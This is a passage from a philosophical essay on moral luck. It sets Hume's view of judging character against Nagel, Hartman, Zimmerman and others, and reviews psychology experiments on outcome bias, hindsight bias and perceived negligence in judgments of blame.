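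This verdict conflicts with another belief most people hold, that we should judge people only for what depends on factors they control. So we should judge two people alike if they differ only in things they could not control. Easier cases support this control principle. We stop blaming a woman for stepping on our foot once we learn that someone pushed her, and we don't think worse of a careful driver because a dog ran under the wheels.

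Nagel suggested that blame for negligence corresponds to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would clear the reckless driver who hits nobody, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. The following formula is closer to what he seems to have had in mind:

blame = fault × (1 + harm)

If blame equals fault × (1 + harm), with recklessness rated as a fault of 3 and a death as a harm of 10, a reckless driver on an empty road gets 3 units of blame and one who kills a pedestrian gets 33. Williams's lorry driver, who is not at fault, gets 0. Under the control principle, both reckless drivers should get 3.

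Nagel denied that we blame people more for a fatal mistake only because the death shocks us. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. She can make both judgments before she knows what has happened. Nagel used the same test against another of Williams's examples, a painter modelled on Gauguin who leaves his family for his art and whom only success can justify. Nagel thought success may decide how the painter feels about leaving, but this feeling is not a moral judgment unless he could have said truthfully, in advance, that becoming a great painter would justify him.

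The test is rather easy to pass. The woman on the stairs also knows in advance that she will feel much guiltier if the baby has drowned, but this does not show that she will deserve to feel guiltier.

### Four kinds of luck

Nagel distinguished four ways in which luck affects what we judge people for. Hume's cases fit into the same scheme:

| Kind of luck | What it affects | Example from the debate | Hume's nearest case |
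|---|---|---|---|
| Resultant | How an action turns out | One of two reckless drivers kills a pedestrian | Snails eat the peaches |
| Circumstantial | The situations and opportunities a person meets | The officer and the emigrant | The virtuous man in a dungeon |
| Constitutive | A person's character and abilities | A man who cannot help feeling envy | A naturally bad temper |
| Causal | The earlier events that determine what a person does | Any choice that has prior causes | Every human action, since Hume thought all have causes |

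A failed rescue is an example of resultant luck. However good the rescuer's will, Nagel thought it matters morally whether he brings a person safely out of a fire or lets him fall twelve storeys in the attempt.

Nagel illustrates circumstantial luck with two men. One served as a concentration camp officer but could have lived quietly and hurt no one if the Nazis had not come to power. The other led a quiet life in Argentina but might have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. We condemn the officer and not the emigrant. Luck has kept the emigrant's possible vice from doing harm, while the dungeon keeps the virtue of Hume's prisoner from doing good. Anyone who gives the prisoner full credit for her character therefore has to decide how much to blame the emigrant for his.

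Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person someone is. An envious man may congratulate his rivals warmly and never do anything to hurt them, but people still think less of him if they learn how he feels. Kant thought it made no sense to condemn anybody for a quality the will cannot control. Nagel found this hard to keep believing, because people go back to condemning such qualities as soon as the argument is over. Causal luck is the old problem of free will, which arises because events before a person's birth may have determined even her choices.

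Applying the control principle to each kind of luck leaves less and less to judge, and Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency shrinks "to an extensionless point". We first set aside the results of an action, then the situation that called for it, then the temperament behind it, and finally the causes of the choice itself.

Nagel thought that giving up the control principle, the obvious response, was too easy. Each time we notice a new way in which somebody lacked control, we feel that it matters, so the principle is more than a rash generalization from a few cases. He compared the problem to scepticism about knowledge, which also arises when people apply ordinary standards consistently. He thought the problem might have no solution, because we think of ourselves as agents, yet anything we do becomes one more event in the world when we look at it closely enough. In his view, events cannot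 deserve blame or praise, though we can deplore or celebrate them.

### Judging character alone

The philosophers closest to Hume in this debate think that people deserve praise and blame only for their character. In *Against the Character Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, Hartman (2020) attributes this view to Norvin Richards (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson (1989), Nicholas Rescher (1990) and Rik Peels (2015), and argues against it.

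Thomson imagined two equally corrupt judges, only one of whom is ever offered a bribe. He takes it, and the other would have done the same. Thomson thought it would be "rank injustice" for God to throw the first into a deeper circle of hell. Peels compared Heinrich, who betrayed a Jewish person in hiding, with Karl, who would have done so if he had known where one was. He thought them equally blameworthy. By the same reasoning, the two reckless drivers deserve equal blame, and the prisoner deserves as much praise as the generous woman in the town.

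Defenders of this view must also explain why the drivers seem unequal. They suggest that people confuse morality with the law, which punishes a death more severely, or mistake clearer evidence of bad character for worse character. They also suggest that the first driver is responsible for more things, including a death, but does not deserve more blame.

Richards, Rescher and Thomson differ on whether people must have acquired their character voluntarily to deserve praise or blame for it. Richards thought so and held that people deserve praise or blame for a trait in proportion to what they contributed to it. On this view, if a man's own choices account for half of his greed, he deserves half the blame for it. Rescher and Thomson disagreed. In Rescher's view, a greedy man deserves condemnation whether or not he chose to be greedy.

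Neither version implies that the officer and the emigrant deserve the same judgment for life. They may have had the same character in 1930, but ten years of running a camp would change a man in ways that ten years of quiet business would not. Killing a pedestrian may also change a driver over time. The view removes luck only from comparisons between people whose characters are the same when we judge them.

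### Whether people make their own characters

Hartman's main objection to Richards is a regress. Suppose a man is to blame for his cruelty because he made himself cruel by acting in certain ways. We can then ask whether he was to blame for those actions:

1. If praise and blame rest only on character, he was to blame for the actions only if they came from an earlier bad trait for which he was already to blame.
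2. He was to blame for the earlier trait only if he had helped to produce it, by still earlier actions.
3. Those actions need another trait behind them, and so on.
4. A life is finite, so the series ends with a child whose first actions came from dispositions the child did nothing to acquire.
5. The child is not to blame for these, so there is no blame to pass on to the man.

Richards could say that the man was directly to blame for his early actions. But then people can be directly to blame for what they do, and the judge who took the bribe is to blame for something extra. Richards could instead treat the early actions only as a condition of responsibility, so that the man need not have been to blame for them. Hartman asks why anyone would want such a condition if the actions themselves contribute no blame.

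Even without the regress, Richards's view leaves people responsible for very little. Nobody can become less jealous just by deciding to. People can go to therapy, choose better company or read about admirable lives, but Hartman points out how many New Year's resolutions have failed by February. On Richards's view, if a tenth of someone's jealousy is her own doing, she deserves a tenth of the blame, and it may be impossible to say what the fraction is. Richards also thought that deserving blame amounts to deserving re-education. It is then puzzling to require that a fault be voluntary, because someone who did not choose a fault needs re-education just as much as someone who did.

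Cyr argues in *The Inescapability of Moral Luck* that luck affects even the character people shape for themselves. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele about Chuck, who enjoys torturing animals but sometimes feels guilty about it. Chuck deliberately does it more often until the guilt goes away. He seems more to blame for his later cruelty than somebody who was always like that. Cyr then adds Charles, who tries to harden himself in the same way but stays squeamish because gusts of wind spoil his shots or he never comes across an animal. Chuck succeeded partly because he had better luck with his shots or with finding animals. Anyone who blames Chuck more because he made his own character must therefore accept that resultant or circumstantial luck can affect how much a person is to blame.

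### The saint and the surgeon

Rescher and Thomson avoid these problems, since they do not care how people came by their characters. Hartman objects with the story of Jim, a saint who acquired all the moral virtues through long effort. A surgeon picks Jim by lottery and replaces his values with every moral vice, leaving his memories and skills intact. Jim now wants to do nasty things to people and would do them if he thought he could get away with it. Hartman agrees that Jim has become a bad person, but finds it very hard to believe that he has become blameworthy through no fault of his own. By Rescher's standard, Jim deserves as much blame as a man who spent years making himself vicious.

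Several critics before Hartman had complained that the character view only moves luck into character, and he makes the complaint more precise. Even someone who blames the killer driver more can accept a weak control principle, that people are to blame only for things that depend at least partly on something they controlled. The death meets this condition because the driver chose to drive recklessly, but Jim's vices do not. So Rescher and Thomson have to reject a principle that even defenders of resultant moral luck can accept, and they leave unexplained why control ever seemed to matter.

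Hume considered this question in *Of natural abilities*, a late section of the *Treatise*. Some moralists said that wit and good sense could not be virtues because nobody chooses to have them. He answered that courage and greatness of mind are just as involuntary. He added that people can hardly ever cure a naturally bad temper, and that we think a stronger one more vicious even though it is less voluntary. He saw no reason why virtue could not be involuntary, as beauty is. He thought moralists had stressed what is voluntary because praise and blame can change how people act but cannot make a dull person quick-witted.

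A follower of Hume can therefore openly accept constitutive luck. The tyrant who locks up a generous woman changes her circumstances but not her mind, whereas the surgeon changes Jim's mind. Jim's new vices are his, however he came by them, and Hume's separation of fortune from disposition does not remove them. The remark about dull men also suggests that control matters to us because blaming people is more useful when they can do something about what they are blamed for.

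Hartman would not accept this as a full answer, because the moral luck debate is about the blame someone deserves simply for having done wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. Hume's explanation concerns the usefulness of blame. This suggests that Hume and Hartman are partly talking about different things. Hume often uses "blame" to mean only the uneasy feeling a spectator has about a bad character. It does not seem unfair to feel uneasy about Jim, though it would be unfair to want him to suffer for what the surgeon did.

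### Being good and deserving praise

Hartman's solution in *Accepting Moral Luck* (2019) separates a person's moral record from their moral worth, developing a proposal that John Greco made in 1995. The record consists of the things for which the person deserves praise or blame, while moral worth is how good or bad they are as a person. For Greco, moral worth depends on what someone freely does and on what she would freely do in a broad range of other circumstances.

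The two drivers have equal moral worth, but only one has caused a death. Hartman thinks the puzzle arises because we correctly notice that neither driver is a worse person, then wrongly conclude that neither is more to blame. *moral luck vice and culpability* (2009) describes a similar pair, a drunk driver who narrowly avoids an accident and his double who kills someone. They are equally bad people, but there is less to blame the first one for.

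The proposal gives the prisoner in Hume's example the same moral worth as the woman in the town, but an almost empty record. Hume could accept nearly all of this. He claimed that people do not call the luckier woman more virtuous, and Hartman does not call her more virtuous either. Smith's imaginary speakers, who esteem a man but owe him nothing, had already separated worth from record in much the same way. Hartman's case against the character view therefore does not refute "virtue in rags", as long as it is a claim about how good a person is and not about what praise she has earned.

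Greco went further. He wanted moral worth to be free of constitutive luck too, so he also counted what people would do if they had grown up differently. Suppose Henry grew up timid and walks away when Tim insults him, but would have hit Tim if he'd had a rougher childhood. On Greco's fullest measure of moral worth, that hypothetical assault counts against Henry. Hartman finds this counterintuitive and drops it, which seems right. We can't infer anything about a prisoner's mind from his being in a dungeon, but a different childhood would have given Henry a different mind.

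The separation works less well for the drivers. One has killed somebody and the other has not, but it is less clear that the driver who killed somebody deserves more blame, rather than the same amount of blame for something worse. Hartman also has to explain why thinking about luck usually makes people gentler, when on his view bad luck can make somebody deserve harsher treatment. In *Moral Luck and the Imperfect Duty to Spare Blame*, he argues that people have a duty to hold back some deserved blame at least some of the time. He reasons that nobody could rationally want to live in a society where everyone got all the angry blame they deserved, because with slightly worse luck any of us might have done something terrible and needed mercy. Someone who thinks the drivers equally blameworthy can reach the same humane conclusion without first raising the unlucky driver's blame.

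There is also something unfair about letting records depend on opportunity, since the prisoner has no chance to improve hers. Philip Swenson (2022) tried to remove the unfairness by looking at what people could expect to deserve. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, Alice meets a drowning child on her walk and Claire meets nobody. Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of rescuing the child, which would earn her 10 units of praise, and a 10% chance of failing to, which would earn her 90 units of blame. Before she acts, her expected desert is

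0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0

Claire's is zero as well, so neither woman started with an advantage.

This is fairer, but it gives odd results for very reliable people. If Alice were 99% certain to help and failure still earned her 90 units of blame, praise and blame would balance only if a rescue earned her about 0.9 units of praise. The more settled her generosity became, the less credit she would get for each generous act. Hume admired the prisoner because her generosity was settled, so a follower of Hume has little reason to accept this way of making things fair.

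### What people would have done

Michael Zimmerman (2002) took the control principle as far as he could without becoming a sceptic. In a passage that Cyr quotes, George shoots and kills Henry, while Georg shoots at Henrik but a bird flies into the bullet's path. Zimmerman said that their responsibility differs in scope but not in degree. George is responsible for more things, since he is responsible for a death, but he is not more responsible than Georg.

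Zimmerman then supposed that Georg sneezed just as he was about to shoot and never fired. Only something outside Georg's control kept him from killing Henrik, so his blame stays the same. It also stays the same if Georg never tried because he was timid, or because he was deaf and missed the insult that would have enraged him. Then there may be nothing that Georg is responsible for, but Zimmerman thought him just as responsible as George because of what he would freely have done. This makes everybody praiseworthy and blameworthy for countless things they never did or thought of doing. Zimmerman conceded only that luck in a person's essential features may be impossible to remove.

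Critics doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would freely have done. Hartman gives a simpler objection. Charles likes gambling but has never been reckless. If he lost his job, he would despair and, out of character, lose the family's savings at a casino. He has not lost his job, but an angel tells his wife Jan what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would be bewildered, since he thinks gambling away one's savings is wrong and has never planned to do it. Nothing in his actual mind corresponds to what Jan is protesting. Her blame seems absurd, and Hartman takes this as evidence that Charles does not deserve it.

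Hume's view is more moderate than Zimmerman's, because what the prisoner would do matters only as a sign of the character she has now. That lets a follower of Hume agree with Hartman about Charles and give a reasonable answer about the emigrant. If the emigrant already hated Jews and enjoyed power over people when he sailed for Argentina, he was a bad man, and only luck kept him from hurting anyone. But he may have had only an ordinary tendency to obey, and would have given way under a regime that rewarded cruelty.

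George Sher has objected that if traits count even when nobody acts on them, this second possibility makes monsters of us all, because almost everyone would do something dreadful in some situation. Judging by tendencies avoids this result, provided that we count mostly ordinary circumstances. Suppose an obedient man does 5 units of good in ordinary life and 1,000 units of harm as an official under a murderous regime, and that one person in a thousand is in that position. His average is

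0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 3.995

A man who would do equal good in ordinary life and refuse to do any harm under the regime averages 4.995. The obedient man has a real fault, but he is not a monster. His average depends on which circumstances we count, as it did for Fabius and Scipio, and would be very different if we counted only Germany in 1940. People choosing an official for a country close to dictatorship would have good reason to give his obedience more weight.

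### Rejecting luck in results without scepticism

According to Hartman, most philosophers in the debate accept circumstantial and constitutive moral luck but deny that results affect blame. Michael Moore argues that they cannot reject luck only in results, because if luck is irrelevant to blame anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere.

Hartman finds that too hasty and argues by analogy from three assassins who have the same plan and intend to carry it out. Sneezy has a sneezing fit and cannot pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but the bullet hits a bird. Bullseye fires and kills the victim. Hartman argues that if a sneeze can make Sneezy less blameworthy than Off-Target, a bird can probably make Off-Target less blameworthy than Bullseye. One could reply that Off-Target and Bullseye performed the same free action, while Sneezy and Off-Target did not. Hartman says this difference matters only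 if blame depends solely on free actions, which is the point in dispute.

The argument is awkward for the majority, but a follower of Hume can reject its first step, because the sneeze is not evidence about Sneezy's character and she is as bad as the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the emigrant, who never formed a murderous plan, is a much more convincing case of circumstantial moral luck than Sneezy. But the more alike the cases of circumstantial and resultant luck are, the more natural it is to say that neither kind changes the blame.

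A follower of Hume still needs a reason to set aside results and situations but not character. Russell supplies one by distinguishing judging by intention from requiring control. Nagel's principle excludes whatever a person does not control, and since nobody controls everything that shaped her, it is hard to say where the exclusions should end. Smith's maxim excludes only results, because under it we judge a person's intention regardless of how it arose. Russell adds that luck in circumstances or character is not moral luck in Smith's sense, because it does not make our feelings conflict with the maxim.

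Russell was writing about Smith, but the same reasoning works for Hume if we replace intention with character. A judgment about character takes in a bad temper that someone was born with, but not the pedestrian, the bird or the dungeon, since none of them is part of anyone's character. Hume can therefore reject resultant luck without the control principle, and he does not face the scepticism that follows from applying that principle everywhere. However, he cannot use "she couldn't help it" as a general excuse for a bad character, as Jim's case showed.

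Other philosophers have also argued against resultant moral luck without relying on control. David Enoch (2019) compared moral judgment to judging a basketball coach who has to choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. If she chose well given what she knew, her choice was rational whether or not the ball went in. Enoch thinks we have reason to want moral judgments to work the same way, because how well people act on the information and options they have predicts their future conduct better than a single result does. This is close to Hume's interest in tendencies, though Hume was judging character rather than individual decisions.

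Matthew Talbert (2024) considers two cases in which a pair of assassins shoots someone dead. In one case either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other both were needed. Theories of causation differ on which pair contributed more to the death. If blame depended on how much someone contributed to a result, we would have to settle that dispute before knowing how much to blame the assassins. Talbert finds this implausible and concludes that the result does not affect how blameworthy they are, although it may affect what they are responsible for.

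Two recent papers defend treating some kinds of luck differently from others. Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, argues that rejecting resultant moral luck alone is a stable position, because other kinds of luck can affect what makes someone responsible but the results of an action cannot. Kahn, in *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters*, points out that in circumstantial luck, what luck affects differs from what we judge, while in resultant and constitutive luck they are the same. Hume's dungeon fits this description of circumstantial luck well, since luck put the prisoner there and we judge her generosity.

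In 2025 Carlson and colleagues offered a new argument for moral luck. They described two people who differ in blameworthiness because only one controls the relevant wrongdoing, although neither has second-order control over which of them has that control. Huete Rodríguez (2026), in *Moral luck and higher-order control*, replies that this is inappropriate judging, not moral luck, since we can evaluate people for their actions and one of the two has no such action to evaluate. If actions are all we may judge, the prisoner has no such action either, and comparing her with the woman in the town would be a mistake. Hume can compare them because he thinks the proper object of judgment is the character behind the actions, and the prisoner has a character even though she has no actions that show it.

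## Experiments on results and blame since 1988

Psychologists test whether people disregard luck as easily as Hume thought. They give people the same story with different endings and compare their ratings.

A difference in the ratings does not by itself show that luck affected anyone's judgment. People may be treating the ending as evidence of something the story left out, such as how careful a driver was.

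### What an accident shows about a driver

Suppose that 100 drivers in a town of 1,000 are reckless, and that in any year 10% of the reckless drivers and 1% of the careful ones have an accident. That makes 10 accidents among the reckless drivers and 9 among the 900 careful ones. An insurer who knows only that a certain driver has had an accident should put the chance that she is reckless at

10 / (10 + 9) ≈ 53%

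Before the accident, the driver had a 10% chance of being reckless. A second accident the next year would raise that chance to about 92%. A year without an accident would lower it only from 10% to about 9%, because most reckless drivers also get through a year without one.

Suppose the insurer thinks a reckless driver deserves 6 units of blame and a careful one deserves none. He gives an unknown driver 0.6 units, going by the odds. If she has an accident he gives her 3.2, and if she has a clean year he gives her 0.55. He blames drivers only for recklessness and uses their accident records to estimate how likely it is, but an experimenter who saw only these ratings might conclude that he blames people for bad luck.

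If the insurer has watched a recording of the whole drive and knows the state of the brakes, he learns nothing more about the driving from the accident. If his rating still rises, he is showing outcome bias, rating a decision as better or worse because of its result when the result gives no new information about the decision. An experiment can demonstrate outcome bias only if the participants already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew and did, or if the result could not be evidence of any of it.

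Hume's view allows the insurer's inference, since he thought we learn about people's characters from signs. He would object only if the insurer still blamed her for the accident after seeing the film.

### Judging a decision whose odds are known

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tried to meet this condition by giving people the odds. In one story, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

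Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this and other medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The experimenters told them to judge the thinking behind each decision. The students gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, decisions averaged 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. The experimenters asked eight students afterwards whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still given higher ratings to the successes.

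The students read both versions of each story, some way apart, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reused the heart operation story with 692 people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

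Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gap was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. Participants had to answer a question about the 8% correctly before giving their rating, so none of them had overlooked the odds.

Someone reading the story could reasonably treat a death as weak evidence that the physician missed something, because the 8% is an average over everyone who has the operation, and he might have noticed that this patient was frailer than most. Baron and Hershey ruled out this inference in another experiment, in which 40 students rated people's choices in a series of gambles. The students were told to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew nothing the students did not.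 In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such pairs of cases, ratings averaged about 10 points higher after a win than after a loss.

The result of a fair wheel's spin is no evidence of the bettor's judgment, so this is outcome bias in the strict sense. The students even rated people who refused a gamble about 5 points higher on average if the gamble would have lost.

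Two of Baron and Hershey's other experiments come closer to Hume's concern with character. In one, 29 students predicted how competent a physician would be at making future decisions. They knew that someone else had carried out the procedure and that no more relevant information was available. Even excluding the students who thought results should count, physicians whose patients did well scored about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale. In 62% of the pairs, though, the students gave both physicians the same rating.

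In the other, 111 members of a class on decision making imagined that a fellow student was choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown proportion of reds. In some versions the fellow student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few reds, but is a mistake after a red one. So a student who switched after losing the first draw had chosen better than one who switched after winning it. But when the student won both draws, 13 of 29 class members became more willing to let him or her choose for them again, and only one became less willing. When the student lost both, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

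Baron and Hershey thought that people learn the useful rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, and then apply it where it does not hold. Hume made much the same point about general rules with his example of the man trembling in the iron cage. Some students had a stranger reason, as they seemed to regard good luck as a lasting trait of the physician, which would make it part of his character rather than his fortune.

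It is less clear whether people think results ought to count. Only 44 of the participants in the replication said they should not take the outcome into account, and even these rated successes 0.75 points higher (*d* = 0.64). Most of the others were fairly sure that they should. These answers may not count against Hume's view that everyone sets fortune aside in general judgments, because "taking the outcome into account" can also mean thinking about what the operation might lead to, as any sensible judge would. People answer differently when the question makes clear that only chance separates two cases.

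### Wrong, blameworthy or punishable

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman 2008) begins with two friends who drive home drunk from a bar and skid on the snow. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Cushman suspected that people find the two men's behaviour equally wrong but want different punishments.

To test this, he wrote stories in which he could separately change what a person believed, what she wanted and what happened. In one of them, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. She either wants to burn the partner's hand or does not. She either thinks that the heat will travel down the metal or thinks that the weld is harmless. Then the partner is burned, or happens to let go in time. Cushman put eight stories of this kind, each in eight versions, to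 160 people for each question he asked. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained:

| Question | Belief | Desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The result hardly affected whether people judged the act wrong. It mattered a good deal for blame and punishment, though less than what Jenny believed. These findings partly support both Smith and Hume. Smith defined demerit as deserving punishment, and people's judgments about punishment did depend on the result. Hume's question about the quality of a person's mind is closer to the question of whether the act was wrong, where the result had little influence.

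Cushman stated what Jenny believed and wanted, so when she tries to burn her partner, readers learn nothing more about her from the result. They may learn something from the result of the accident, because the story doesn't say whether her belief was sensible. A reader who learns that the partner was burned may reasonably suspect that Jenny should have checked with the teacher or offered some gloves.

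Another of Cushman's experiments is harder to explain as an inference about Jenny's character. In this one, she tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less for her attempt than they did when nobody was burned. The second piece of metal is not evidence about her malice, so someone judging her character should ignore it.

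Cushman explained this by two competing processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an action and consider the mind behind it. If something else burns the partner, the first process leads people to conclude that Jenny didn't cause the harm, and they blame her less. If there is no harm, the first process doesn't begin, and people judge her by her intention alone. People might therefore blame Smith's man with the pistol less if he missed and his enemy then fell down the stairs and broke a leg than if his enemy had been unharmed.

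### Two mothers side by side

Cushman's participants saw only one version of any story, so they could not compare good and bad fortune as Hume's spectator does. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested whether making this comparison changes people's judgments.

Kneer and Machery used a story like Nagel's about the baby in the bath. Anna is filling a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes that he will, and leaves the room for five minutes. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In the first study, 196 people each read about only one of the mothers. In the second, 95 people read about both and rated each one. Kneer and Machery then repeated both studies with a story about a toymaker who does not test a new paint for lead. This time 254 people read one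 version and 320 read both.

| Judgment | Effect of the result on people who saw one case (*d*): bath, toymaker | People who saw both cases and rated them the same: bath, toymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44, 0.36 | 89%, 89% |
| Blame | 0.39, 0.33 | 87%, 83% |
| Punishment | 0.79, 1.07 | 64%, 55% |

People who see only one case judge the unlucky person more harshly, but when people see both, more than four in five blame the two equally. A reluctance to give different numbers to similar stories doesn't fully explain this agreement, because when Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people directly whether Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, 87% agreed. After the toymaker story, 83% also agreed with the general claim that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy if only chance makes one result worse.

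Kneer and Machery concluded that the puzzle of luck in results largely disappears, because few people have the intuition that creates it. This is a serious problem for philosophers who start from what "most people" think about the two drivers. Their finding does not settle whether the unlucky driver deserves more blame, since a majority could be wrong about that. The minority who judge the lucky and unlucky agents differently might also be larger for other stories. Kneer and Machery mention two earlier studies in which people could compare the cases, and only about two thirds judged the two agents alike.

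Kneer and Machery's results for blame also differ from Cushman's. Blame resembled punishment in his experiments and wrongness in theirs. The wording may explain the difference, since Cushman asked how much "blame" a person deserves and Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" she is. Cushman told them he suspected this, and they mention unpublished findings that people's answers about blame depend more on outcomes than their answers about blameworthiness do. If so, a small change of wording can move people from something like Smith's question to something like Hume's.

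Punishment remained the exception. Over a third of the people who compared the mothers, and nearly half of those who compared the toymakers, chose different punishments for the two. Their answers may still be consistent, because someone can think Anna no worse than Beth and also think that a court should respond to a death, perhaps to deter other parents.

### Hindsight and negligence

To find out why a single story has a different effect, Kneer and Machery asked 566 people what they thought the mother knew. The drowning did not lead them to think Anna had known or believed that an accident was likely. But they agreed more strongly that she *should* have believed it, averaging 5.7 out of 7 for Anna and 5.2 for Beth. They also put the probability of an accident at 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth. A statistical analysis suggested that the drowning made an accident seem more probable, which made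 Anna seem more negligent and so more to blame.

Kneer and Machery regard this as hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once we know it happened. They call the resulting verdict a performance error, like misreading "The old man the boat", a grammatical sentence in which "man" is the verb.

The size of the gap does not prove that anyone made an error, though. Suppose a reader is unsure how dangerous it is to leave a toddler by a bath, and thinks the chance of an accident is equally likely to be 36% or 70%. A drowning is more likely if the true figure is 70%, so learning of one should move her toward that figure. By the same arithmetic as for the insurer, her best estimate becomes 58% after a drowning and 47% after a safe return, almost exactly the averages people gave.

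The smaller gap when people see both cases does not prove error either, though Kneer and Skoczeń rely on it in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023) to argue that the effect is a bias. Someone who reads about both mothers knows that the same conduct led to a death in one case but not in the other. She has the same evidence about the danger in each case, so she should give the same estimate for both, even if she judged carefully when she had only one story. Brian Hedden's *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019) defends hindsight more generally.

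One of Kneer and Skoczeń's stories gives them better evidence. Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she thinks there will be no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Readers who learned of the flood thought that Ms Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year. They may be justified in concluding from the flood that floods are more likely than they had thought, but it is much harder to justify concluding that she had less reason for her belief, when nobody in the story could see the rain coming.

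Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people in all, partly to find a remedy. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, as did asking them to imagine a different outcome. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand worked best. A court can do that for an unlucky defendant. Like the recording of the drive, the expert's statement means the judge doesn't have to infer the risk from the result. It should help whether people infer too much from results or only as much as they should.

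Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, think that most experiments in this field have left out negligence. When people aren't told how careful someone was, they assume that a person who caused an accident was careless, and the worse the accident, the more careless they assume the person was. In an earlier study that the paper describes, people thought a driver was equally negligent whether they had been told she was careless or had no information about her care.

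Three studies used a case from 1984 to test how results affect blame. Peter Garmess came home, heard noises upstairs, fetched his gun and shot at a moving shadow in his daughter's room, killing a burglar. In 1989, Alicke and Davis found that people rated Garmess's blame at 3.6 out of 10 in this version, and at 5.8 when the dead man was instead a family friend. Enzle and Hawkins found in 1992 that the difference disappeared if Garmess carried a baseball bat, which people consider less negligent than a gun. Mazzocco and colleagues repeated this in 2004 and found a difference with both weapons, and a slight one even when Garmess was unarmed and only called out.

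Nobes and colleagues repeated the bat and gun experiment with 300 people. The victim's identity and the weapon each had only a slight effect on judgments of blame, wrongness and punishment, which depended strongly on how negligent people thought Garmess had been. In a second experiment, with 241 people, the suspected intruder was either harmed or unharmed. The outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment, but it still affected blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence.

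Nobes and Martin had found a similar pattern for drivers in *They should have known better* (2022). Most people punished a driver severely only if the driver was negligent and the result was bad. That is close to Nagel's suggestion that fault multiplies harm, although he was writing about blame rather than punishment.

This evidence favours the view that people who seem to blame others for bad luck mostly blame them for carelessness they infer from it. But these studies only measured perceived negligence, and people can adjust that judgement to suit a verdict they have already reached. Alicke holds that a bad result makes people want to blame someone, and that they then find him negligent to justify the blame. Negligence also cannot explain why people thought less of the man who lost at roulette, or why a burn from another piece of metal helped Jenny.

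The average effect may be modest outside the laboratory stories. Nobes and colleagues cite Robbennolt's (2000) review of many studies, in which the severity of a result had an average correlation of 0.17 with blame and 0.08 with responsibility. Squaring these correlations shows that severity explains about 3% of the variation in blame and less than 1% of the variation in responsibility.

### Accidents in Fiji

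Most of these participants were American students or Americans recruited online. Hume thought moral approval was the same in China as in England, so it matters whether people elsewhere separate results from intentions the same way.

Barrett and colleagues (2016) and McNamara and colleagues (2019) compared moral judgments in several cultures, including small-scale societies. In one of their stories, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated stranger in the face, badly bruising his eye. As Nobes and colleagues report, both teams found that cultures vary widely in how much weight they give to intentions and results. The Yasawan people of Fiji judged accidental harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm, the opposite of what Hume would expect. McNamara and colleagues inferred that Yasawans judge more by results than by intentions.

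Nobes and colleagues object that Yasawans may expect people to take more care, and so blame the man for the fault of not looking where he was going, not just for his bad luck. Nobody had measured how negligent the Yasawans thought he was, so the evidence is open to both readings. A better test would be to tell people in Fiji about two equally clumsy men, only one of whom hits anybody, and ask whether one is worse than the other.

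In *Mental states*, a recent review, Kupfer (2026) says that the weight people give to intentions depends on the kind of judgment they are making. People consider mental states most when judging how wrong an act was, and they also infer from a result what the person must have been thinking. On this view, a society that appears to ignore mental states may ignore them only for some purposes, such as deciding who owes compensation for a black eye.

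### How easy the effort is

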